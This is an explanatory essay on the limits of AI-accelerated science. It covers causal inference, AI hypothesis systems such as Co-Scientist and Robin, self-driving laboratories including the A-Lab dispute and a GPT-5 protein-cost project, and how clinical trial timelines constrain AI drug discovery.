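A computational physicist replied in 2023 with the essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Its main objection is that too many theories fit the frames. The apple may fall because masses attract each other, but the camera could also be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert a constant force on everything. The essay includes pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

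Noise is a further obstacle. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons}$$

The essay puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. Averaging $n$ independent measurements reduces random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so even if the breeze were purely random, it would take more than $10^{19}$ videos to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. The breeze also causes a systematic error, because two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, and averaging cannot remove an error that always points the same way. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, but he had to build special equipment and shield it from draughts.

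Commenters defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that both theories of gravity predict almost the same fall, so the video gives no reason to prefer Newton's. They added that a superintelligence might find Einstein's just as simple. This fairly answers the objection that a superintelligence would never think of general relativity. But an engineer needs to know which theory to rely on, so having a theory on a long list of candidates is of little use.

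Yudkowsky's own story illustrates the difference. In it, many physicists of Einstein's ability work for years on the first picture and are left with two theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture rule out one of them.

Some facts are also accidents of history, which nobody can deduce from unrelated evidence. Yudkowsky grants that a bit carries no information about anything it does not correlate with. Even someone who knew all of physics could not work out which mutations a patient's tumor has without examining some trace of them. Biology is full of such facts because chance events have shaped every genome.

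Yudkowsky is still right that a better method can need far less data, as the learned weather models showed. His argument is strongest where the truth is simple and existing records contain evidence about it.

### Why correlations leave causes open

Even a perfect reasoner with unlimited records can get stuck on a question of cause, because different causes can produce identical records. Suppose that doctors measure a protein in the blood of 1,000 people:

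| | Have the disease | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|
| High protein | 400 | 100 |
| Low protein | 100 | 400 |

One explanation is that high protein causes the disease (*protein → disease*). Half of the people have high protein for unrelated reasons, and 80% of them get the disease, compared with 20% of the others. Another is that the disease causes high protein (*disease → protein*). Half of the people get the disease for unrelated reasons, and 80% of them develop high protein, compared with 20% of the healthy. Both diagrams predict exactly this table, so the doctors couldn't tell which is right even if they took the same measurements from a million people.

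An intervention separates them. If a drug keeps everyone's protein low from the start, then

$$P(\text{disease} \mid do(\text{protein low})) = \begin{cases} 0.2 & \text{if protein} \to \text{disease} \\ 0.5 & \text{if disease} \to \text{protein} \end{cases}$$

The notation $do(\cdot)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the value instead of observing it. The drug prevents 300 of the 500 cases in the first scenario and none in the second.

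In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) argues that training models on ever more data will not be enough for science, because such training can capture any pattern in the data but only as a correlation, while scientists need to know what happens when they deliberately change something. The argument is strong for passive measurements, such as the atlas of unaltered cells that did little to improve predictions of altered ones. It is weaker for scientific papers, because many of them report experiments, and a model trained on them can learn the results of other people's interventions.

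Passive records can sometimes distinguish cause from effect. A cause comes before its effect, so doctors who measured the protein for years before anyone fell ill could rule out some explanations. But they could not rule out a hidden third factor, such as an infection that first raises the protein and later causes the disease.

### Natural experiments and genetic variation

Sometimes chance creates a comparison that an experimenter would otherwise have to set up. In London in the 1850s, two companies supplied water to houses on the same streets, and one of them had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. The physician John Snow counted 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 315 per 10,000 among the other company's. Because the customers were neighbors who lived similar lives but drank different water, the water was the most likely cause.

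Genetic variation provides similar accidents in every generation, since chance largely decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits. If a variant changes the level of a protein, and affects a disease only through that protein, then researchers can estimate

$$\text{effect of protein on disease} = \frac{\text{effect of variant on disease}}{\text{effect of variant on protein}}$$

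Epidemiologists call this method Mendelian randomization, and they have used it to test whether two kinds of cholesterol affect heart disease. In 2006 Cohen and colleagues reported that Black Americans who had inherited a disabled copy of the gene PCSK9 had 28% less LDL ("bad") cholesterol on average and 88% less coronary heart disease, which showed that LDL contributes to the disease. People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol also have fewer heart attacks, but Voight and colleagues found in 2012 that a variant that raises HDL gave no protection, so HDL is apparently not the cause of the lower risk.

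The method has limits that better reasoning cannot remove. A genetic variant may affect the disease by a route other than the one being studied, which biases the estimate. The estimate also reflects a lifelong difference, while a patient may start taking a drug at 60. And the method works only where there is natural variation to study. An AI system could search health records for such variation much faster than people can, but not every drug a chemist might design has a genetic variant that mimics its effect.

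### Hypotheses from papers and databases

Several AI systems now look for untested hypotheses that existing evidence supports. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes one built from agents, which are copies of a language model with different jobs. Some propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament ranks them by comparing two at a time. Most of the computing goes into checking claims against papers and databases. Human scientists then run the experiments.

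Co-Scientist's most famous result matched one that a laboratory already had. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the system returned five explanations within two days and ranked the team's unpublished answer first: the bacteria's mobile DNA takes tails from viruses and uses them to enter new species. The team had already published part of this answer in a 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take virus tails. Co-Scientist still had to infer the rest, but that was a smaller step than a decade of work suggests. Much of that time also went into proving the answer, which Co-Scientist did not do.

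Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is encouraging but weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than an expert. If two of the five drugs worked, there was a 30% chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three by luck. Google Cloud (2026) also reports successes with existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, again in laboratory cells, after cancer specialists had selected which proposals to test.

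Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses the results of experiments and uses them to propose the next ones. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched 151 papers for possible mechanisms and selected a strategy of helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 drugs. People tested five of the top-ranked candidates, and one, Y-27632, increased the clearing. After a second round of ten drugs, the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

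The size of the effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil made the cells take up 7.5 times as much material as untreated ones, while a human analysis put the figure at 1.75. The cells were given fluorescent beads instead of the cell debris that Robin had suggested, because beads were easier to get. Ghareeb (2026) reports in *Robin* that later tests used cells taken directly from human retinas, which are a closer match to the eye than the cell line in the first study. The claims have become more modest. The 2025 preprint described "a novel treatment", while the abstract of the 2026 *Nature* version, quoted in the blog post *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), refers to "promising therapeutic candidates".

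Critics questioned whether the idea was new. Y-27632 and ripasudil both block an enzyme called ROCK, and researchers had already suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease. Robin's literature search had also found a paper showing that Y-27632 helps these same cells clear debris. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran quotes the neuroscientist Konrad Kording as saying that "anyone in the field would have known" the hypothesis was meaningful. FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form. Both can be right, since specialists can find an idea obvious and still not test it for years.

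In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery made from raw data rather than papers. Its scientists asked the AI model Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. An agent found that the DNA beside the gene for one of the 20 contains a repeating pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic estimates that the same analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

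Nobody yet knows what the new enzyme system does, and finding out will take laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the results as early. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished research contains "essentially the same finding". He and his colleagues had also been sharing their research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the model learned of the pattern from them, its discovery was not independent. Otherwise, two groups found the same pattern in existing sequences, which makes it more likely to matter.

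These systems reduce the work of reading and analysis more than they reduce the number of experiments. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin as largely straightforward claims that a certain drug will work for a certain disease. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that people also did the laboratory work in Virtual Lab, another biology system. Google DeepMind itself expects the shortage of experimental capacity to get worse, because ideas are becoming easy to generate while tests remain slow and expensive. The systems could still reduce the number of experiments if a larger share of their ideas were right, but a handful of successes with no published count of failures is not enough to show that.

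### Choosing the most informative experiment

A laboratory with more ideas than it can test has to choose. One way is to pick the experiment $e$ with the highest expected information gain, which is the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty that will remain, on average, after the result $y$:

$$\text{EIG}(e) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta \mid y, e)\big], \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

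Here $\theta$ is the unknown answer, $p_i$ is the probability of each possible answer, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium, and all are equally likely. The uncertainty is $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. A perfect test that rules out half of the remaining compounds yields one bit, so ten such tests find the answer. A test of a single compound will almost certainly come back negative, so it yields only about 0.011 bits on average. Testing one compound at a time takes about 512 tests on average.

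A chemist looking for the one active compound among 1,024 can rule out half of them at once by mixing 512 in one tube and testing the mixture. Ten such tests are enough to find it, and they can all run at the same time. The chemist numbers the compounds from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary, then puts every compound whose first digit is 1 into the first tube, every compound whose second digit is 1 into the second, and so on. The ten results, recorded as 1 for active and 0 for inactive, are the digits of the active compound's number.

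Real problems rarely divide so neatly. A compound may be too dilute to detect in a mixture of 512, or two compounds may cancel each other out. If each halving test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it provides only about 0.53 bits of information, and the chemist needs around 19 tests instead of ten. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that after a failed experiment, an AI system also has to determine whether the hypothesis was wrong or whether a chemical, an instrument or the procedure was at fault.

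The calculation also depends on the list of candidates. If none of the 1,024 compounds works, or if nobody has thought of the true theory, the method will still narrow the list efficiently, but every answer on it will be wrong. Inventing a new kind of measurement may then be more useful than choosing among existing ones, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that every current system can perform only limited kinds of experiment.

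Chemists often want the best recipe rather than a complete understanding, and for this they use Bayesian optimization. A program fits a surrogate model to the results so far, then estimates the likely outcome $\mu$ of each untested recipe and the uncertainty $\sigma$ in that estimate. A common rule is to try the recipe with the highest

$$\mu + \kappa\sigma$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the program explores. With $\kappa = 2$, a recipe with an expected yield of 60% and an uncertainty of 15 points scores 90. It beats a safer one with an expected yield of 75% and an uncertainty of 5 points, which scores 85.

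### How many experiments these methods save

The measured savings vary widely. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), by King, Whelan and colleagues, describes a program that chose experiments to find out what certain yeast genes do. Its experiments cost about a hundredth as much as randomly chosen ones, and about a third as much as those chosen by always picking the cheapest one next. It did about as well as people. In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (2021), by Shields, Stevens and colleagues, expert chemists played a game in which they tried to improve a reaction in as few experiments as possible. Bayesian optimization needed fewer experiments on average than the chemists and gave more consistent results.

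Adesiji, Wang and colleagues collected such comparisons in *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025). In the median study, the program reached a given result with about a sixth as many experiments as the method it was compared with. Savings tended to be larger when there were more settings to adjust. A random search soon comes close to the best combination of two settings, but almost never does when there are ten.

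The choice of comparison explains much of the remaining spread. In King's study, the same program looks a hundred times better than random choice but no better than a person. Few chemists choose experiments at random, so savings measured against random choice overstate what a laboratory would gain. The result also depends on when the comparison stops. If good recipes are common, any method finds one quickly, so the program can save few experiments.

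Sixfold savings would cut the 40 days at the bench in the hypothetical 100-day project to about 7, raising the maximum speed-up from 2.5 times to 15. But this assumes that the experiments run one after another. A program that uses each result to choose the next experiment has to run them in sequence, so ten well-chosen experiments of a week each take ten weeks. A laboratory with enough equipment could run 60 poorly chosen ones side by side in a single week. Programs can also choose experiments in batches, which takes less time than choosing them one by one but uses more materials.

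## Laboratories run by machines

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the software uses the results to choose the next round. Such laboratories already do useful work with materials that suit their equipment, but people still stock and repair them and check their more surprising results.

### One trip round the loop

Choosing what to test is the easiest step to automate. An optimization program can do it, or a language model can propose recipes. People still set the goal and list the permitted ingredients. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, calls the best of these laboratories "fenced-in explorers" because they can propose only what they are equipped to test. Proposals also outnumber tests. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a program produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids in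 yeast, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. The researchers then picked hypotheses about five of the amino acids for the robots to test.

The next step is to turn the plan into instrument commands. A chemist can tell a colleague to warm a mixture gently, but a robot needs a temperature, a time and a position on the heater. Al-Ittihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يساعد العلماء على التواصل مع الروبوتات* reports that a scientist and an engineer at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory could spend weeks working out such details for one experiment. The laboratory's AutoLabs program, which uses an OpenAI model, translated five test experiments of increasing difficulty into steps for the robot. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a wrong command, unlike a wrong sentence, can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

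A laboratory that needs a new kind of operation usually has to hire specialist engineers. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues describe AI agents that develop the robot skills needed themselves. Their system worked out a 19-stage robotic procedure for making tiny semiconductor crystals in 96 wells. It used force sensors for insertions too fine for the cameras to guide. Researchers still set the goals and approved the plans.

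Preparing samples is harder to automate. Robots can readily dispense thin liquids, but Coley lists sticky powders, viscous liquids and sensitive intermediate chemicals among the materials that require better robots. If powder clings to the scoop, too little reaches the crucible. People also prepare many of the stock solutions and load them into the machines.

Once loaded, the machines can run overnight unless something goes wrong. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes how a stuck rack, a spilled sample or an empty supply of powder can halt Berkeley's A-Lab. A graduate student then gets an alert, checks the cameras from home and tries to fix the problem. Halting is better than carrying on with an empty vial, which can happen when robots miss an error. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving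 laboratories* (2026) reports that robots in most self-driving laboratories do not detect or correct errors as they work, and describes a camera system for catching them.

Measurement is largely automatic, and software can interpret the results if people can specify what to look for. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an AI agent directed measurements to find the best oxidant for a reaction. It flagged samples that the robot had failed to transfer and picked the best oxidant and amount. An independent analysis of the same data gave the same ranking. The agent could not control the instrument directly, and a researcher had to approve each set of experiments before it began. Results are harder to interpret when the product may be a previously unknown substance, as the A-Lab's developers discovered.

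### The dispute over the A-Lab

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders, such as possible battery materials. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues gave the lab a list of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed the powders and baked them. An instrument then measured the product's X-ray pattern, and a program inferred from it which compounds the product contained. If a recipe failed, the software proposed another.

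Chemistry World reports that the original claims were 21 experiments a day for 17 days and 41 new compounds from 58 attempts. That is about nine experiments for each new compound.

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, said that the analysis had "very serious problems". Similar arrangements of atoms can produce nearly identical X-ray patterns. Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues then examined the products and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. One objection, also raised about GNoME's crystals, was that metals often mix in a real powder, so a predicted "new" compound may be a known one.

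By January 2026 the A-Lab's developers had corrected their paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. They removed one compound from the list of successes because it had been in the software's training data, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40, and found the other four inconclusive. If the removed compound is also excluded from the total, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%. They removed "novel" from the title and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science.

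The A-Lab made most of the compounds on its list with little human help, which is an achievement in a field that depends on powders that are hard to handle, but the claim of discovery did not hold up. The machines finished in 17 days, but it took more than two years to settle what they had made. Much of that time probably went on argument and peer review, which faster robots would not shorten.

### GPT-5 and the cost of making protein

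Biologists can make a protein without living cells by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and other ingredients. The number of possible recipes is enormous. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a language model to look for a cheaper recipe.

GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate testing 78 recipes four times. Ginkgo's machines mixed the ingredients, usually kept them warm for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the resulting fluorescent protein glowed. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round. It tested 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in six rounds over six months. The cheapest recipe used $422 of ingredients per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

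A program rejected designs that the machines could not run, and only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one of those, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well contained only two sugars and produced nothing.

People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instrument instructions. Eight people shared the loading and the manual experiments, and six others monitored the machines remotely. In the first round, yields from identical mixtures could vary by more than 40%. GPT-5 criticised this in its notes, but the staff reduced the typical variation to 17%, partly by diluting some ingredients and replacing others that came out of solution.

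GPT-5's own contribution is hard to isolate. Before the fourth round, the staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, and gave the model internet access and a paper describing the previous best recipe. Results then improved sharply. The extract and DNA had made up over 90% of the old recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's standard reaction used less of both. By a rough calculation, that change alone would have reduced the cost to about $560 per gram if the yield had stayed the same, and this reduction accounts for half of the total saving. GPT-5's recipes may have kept the yield up, but the study cannot show this. Smith and colleagues also did not give a conventional optimization program the same number of plates for comparison.

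The figures for the old recipe also come from its developers' publication, not from a side-by-side test. Everyone who wrote the study had worked for one of the two companies. Smith and colleagues tried one of the improved recipes on 12 other proteins, and only six were produced in amounts visible with a standard laboratory test. The study provides much stronger evidence that a language model can direct thousands of valid experiments than that it can choose experiments better than existing methods do.

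### AutoDNA

The strongest peer-reviewed result of 2026 is probably AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that its developers described in *Nature* in November. Its AI agents search the literature, choose ingredients, write the control code and analyse the results. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) explains that the developers described every instrument's abilities in a common form so that the agents could combine more than 20 types of equipment.

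In the longest test, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back without errors, which took 11,382 machine operations. If a single failed operation would have ruined the run, even a 50% chance of success would have required a failure rate of about one in 16,000 operations. The real requirement was probably looser, because DNA storage systems usually include extra data for correcting errors.

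Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) describes the other tests. AutoDNA matched experts' yields in making DNA with enzymes and identified a known cancer mutation. It also ran several procedures at once, finishing 3.2 times faster. People restocked the chemicals and maintained the machines.

These tests had answers the developers could check, so AutoDNA avoided the kind of dispute that followed the A-Lab's claims. But the tests show that AutoDNA can do what skilled biologists already do, and none of them produced a discovery. DNA work also suits machines unusually well, since most of it involves moving small amounts of liquid between standard containers.

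### Three ways to save time

Automation can let a laboratory run more experiments a day, reach a discovery with fewer experiments, or wait less between rounds. Companies often describe all three simply as speed, but they have very different effects when a reaction is slow. If a project needs $R$ rounds, its length is

$$T = R\,(r + w)$$

where $r$ is the reaction time and $w$ is the time each round takes for everything else, including design, preparation, queues and analysis.

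The six-month OpenAI and Ginkgo project had six rounds of 20-hour reactions. If all the plates in a round had reacted together, the reactions would have taken five days in total. Even if the staff had run every round in ten consecutive batches, they would have taken 50 days. The remaining time went on things such as improving ingredients and waiting for machines. At busy times, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours because the laboratory had other work.

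The table simplifies this to six rounds of 30 days, with one day of reaction and 29 days of everything else.

| Change | Rounds | Days per round | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 + 29 | 180 |
| Twice as many experiments a day, still in six rounds | 6 | 1 + 29 | 180 |
| Half as many experiments, in three rounds | 3 | 1 + 29 | 90 |
| Other work cut to one day per round | 6 | 1 + 1 | 12 |
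| Three rounds, with one day of other work in each | 3 | 1 + 1 | 6 |

Shorter waits save by far the most time. Once the waits are short, the number of rounds matters most, because six one-day reactions that depend on one another take at least six days. Running more experiments a day makes each round larger, which saves time only if the project then needs fewer rounds. The table slightly understates the value of faster machines. If the machines spent half of the 29 days working through plates, doubling their speed would save about 44 days over the project.

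How quickly an automated laboratory can learn depends partly on how long each reaction takes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a system that makes light-emitting crystals in tiny flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, and used each result to adjust the next recipe. If each reaction took a day, running the same experiments one after another would take four months. Running them in 12 batches of ten would cut that to 12 days, but the system would have fewer chances to use its results to adjust the recipes.

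OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) identifies iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science and claims that autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. The project's dates are stronger evidence that iteration is a bottleneck than that autonomous laboratories remove it. The first three rounds took about 40 days each and the last three about 20, which was still many times longer than the reactions took.

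### Capacity and cost

Public programmes publish figures for equipment more often than for discoveries. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that Sargent and colleagues have built seven self-driving laboratories, for work ranging from medicines to polymers, and have tested 30 catalysts in two hours. Carnegie Mellon University has 60,000 square feet of shared robotic laboratories with more than 80 major instruments, but these figures don't measure how many useful results the laboratories produce.

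Claims about speed vary just as much. Sisson reports that the A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but doesn't explain how anyone measured this. AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material* says that the robotic laboratories at Argonne National Laboratory could speed up discovery by tens to hundreds of times, which is a hope rather than a measurement. The claim for Pacific Northwest's robot is smaller and more specific, at five to ten times as many experiments as people could do by hand. Coley argues that the right measure is how quickly a laboratory learns, not how many experiments it runs per day.

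Investors have put large sums into AI-run laboratories. Coley mentions seed rounds (a company's first large investments) of $100 million, and in 2025 Lila Sciences announced one of $200 million and Periodic Labs one of $300 million. These sums reflect investors' expectations and are not evidence that the companies can meet them.

Ginkgo's capacity is better documented. In the last two months of its project with OpenAI, it tested about 15,000 recipes, or about 250 a day. Smith and colleagues say that ingredients and disposable supplies cost more than staff in such laboratories, but they publish no accounts to support this. If they are right, replacing the remaining staff would save little money, and running ten times as many experiments would cost nearly ten times as much. Choosing better experiments would then save a laboratory more money than the time saved would suggest.

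### Hands-on skill

Written methods leave out much of the hands-on skill that experiments need. Coley compares today's AI-generated recipes to a classroom exercise in which children write instructions for a robot to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich and discover how much they left out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models could make up for beginners' lack of experience. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Participants had eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks without human guidance. Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them.

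That amounts to four people in one group and five in the other, so the result is very uncertain. The models' effect could plausibly be anywhere from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to raising it to about 2.6 times. People with language models tended to get further through the procedures and succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, but each of these differences could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues' best estimate is that the models help modestly.

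The low success rate in both groups is more informative than the gap between them. Everyone could look up written instructions and try each task as often as they liked, yet about 94% did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements. The models also gave wrong advice about materials in one task, so poor manual skill was not the only obstacle. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show how much newer ones would help, and it did not test whether models help experienced scientists.

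Robots face the same shortage of recorded skill, and laboratories often avoid it by changing the experiment. PoLARIS works with flowing droplets, so no machine has to scoop or pour. When Ginkgo's dispenser worked poorly, the staff diluted the ingredients and replaced one with a version that stayed dissolved. Such changes let simple machines do work that once needed a careful technician, and they can spread quickly because machine settings are easy to copy. However, each new type of experiment needs its own redesign, which some materials may not allow. Coley thinks the molecules society needs most are unlikely to be within reach of today's push-button systems.

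## Tests that take years: clinical trials and other slow measurements

The reactions in Ginkgo's protein project took only 20 hours each, so better organization could have cut most of the six months the project took. But a company that wants to know how a drug affects a lung disease over a year has to treat patients for a year, however quickly it found the drug.

### Waits that extra experiments cannot shorten

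Running more experiments at once saves time when researchers are counting events that happen all the time. Suppose that a trial needs $d$ heart attacks before doctors can tell whether a drug prevents them. With $n$ patients, each with a yearly risk $h$, the wait in years is about

$$t = \frac{d}{n h}$$

If a trial needs to record 400 heart attacks and each patient's risk is 2% a year, it takes two years with 10,000 patients or one year with 20,000.

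Adding patients does not speed up a trial when the effect takes time to appear. Treating 52 times as many people for a week each would not show what a year of treatment does to scarred lungs. Large trials can reveal rare side effects, but not ones that appear after the trial ends. Doctors began giving the hormone DES to pregnant women in the 1940s, but Herbst and colleagues did not link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971, when the daughters were teenagers and young adults.

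Aging takes even longer to study. In the late 1980s two American groups put rhesus monkeys on a reduced diet to see whether they would live longer. Their main survival results, published in 2009 and 2012, disagreed, partly because the two diets differed. Correcting a design flaw in such a study takes another 20 years.

Engineers can sometimes make materials age faster by heating them. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C of warming, so a plastic part kept 40 °C above its working temperature ages about 16 times as fast, and ten years of aging takes seven or eight months. But heat can also cause damage that would never occur in normal use, so engineers have to check the method against parts that aged naturally. Some laboratories test power-station steels, which stretch slowly under load, for 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years.

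Large instruments can take years to build, though no natural process sets the time. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine first ran in 2008. Budgets, factories and engineering problems accounted for those 14 years, and better planning might shorten the next such project.

### Where the ten years go

New drugs normally go through three phases of trials. Phase I checks safety and dosage, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands.

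The whole sequence took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to figures from the research company IQVIA in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Recruitment lengthened from 14.9 to 16.3 months per trial. At that average, recruiting patients for three trials in a row would take about four years, though Phase I recruitment is usually faster. Between trials, companies analyze results, raise money and decide whether to continue. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months.

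In two current trials for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, the time needed to observe the disease makes up roughly a third of the trial's length. Both treat each patient for 52 weeks. Celea Therapeutics is recruiting about 1,100 people in more than 30 countries and expects results in the second half of 2029, about three years after its first patient. The other trial, of the drug rentosertib, began in September 2026 and should report in October 2029. A year of treatment leaves about two years to recruit its 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals, or one patient per hospital every three or four months.

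The pandemic showed how far money and urgency can shorten the remaining time. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their COVID-19 vaccine in late July 2020, enrolled about 44,000 people, and had US authorization by December. Volunteers were plentiful, regulators examined data as it arrived, and the virus spread so fast that the trial soon had the 170 infections it needed for its main analysis. A trial of a vaccine against a rarer disease would have taken much longer to reach that number.

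### What a better success rate is worth

Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, three for discovery and seven for trials and approval. By Amdahl's law, instant discovery would make the process only $10/7 \approx 1.4$ times faster. Now suppose discovery still takes three years but the chance of approval rises from 10% to 20%. Each drug would still take ten years, but every 100 drugs that enter trials would lead to 20 approvals on average instead of 10.

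Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) put the success rate for drugs entering Phase I at 6.7%, based on trials between 2014 and 2023. Faster discovery would give companies more candidates, but testing them takes patients, clinics and money that are already scarce, and at the same success rate, most of the extra candidates would fail. Choosing better candidates can therefore increase the supply of new medicines more than finding candidates faster, although a patient who is already ill may care more about speed.

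### The record of AI-discovered drugs

The most widely cited count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who in 2024 examined 75 compounds that AI-focused companies had put into trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarizes their results: 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase I and four of ten in Phase II. Because the samples are so small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 97% in Phase I and from 12 to 74% in Phase II.

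The Phase I result is well above the historical range of 40 to 65%. Whether the Phase II result is an improvement depends on the baseline. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives a historical average of about 40%, which would mean no improvement, while BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites an industry average of 29%.

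*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible reason for the difference between the phases. Phase I mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II tests whether acting on the chosen target, usually a protein, helps patients. AI seems to have improved the design of molecules more than the choice of targets.

The Phase I advantage may partly reflect selection. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, object that most AI programs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and that many of the outcomes come from their own announcements.

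A fairer comparison is between small companies that use AI and similar companies that don't. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that the AI group succeeded in 75% of Phase I trials over the latest three years, substantially more than the others, and did about as well as them in Phase II. Roland reasons that if AI only postponed failures, the Phase II rate would have dropped. The AI group was again small. The trade association BIO put the overall chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I at 7.9% for 2011 to 2020, with 52% of drugs passing Phase I. Raising that 52% to 75%, with later phases unchanged, would lift the overall chance to about 11%.

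Several drugs have failed. Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181 after Phase I, although *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes its safety results as favorable. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. Scans of patients taking Recursion's REC-994, a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, were encouraging after a year, but longer follow-up did not confirm the improvement.

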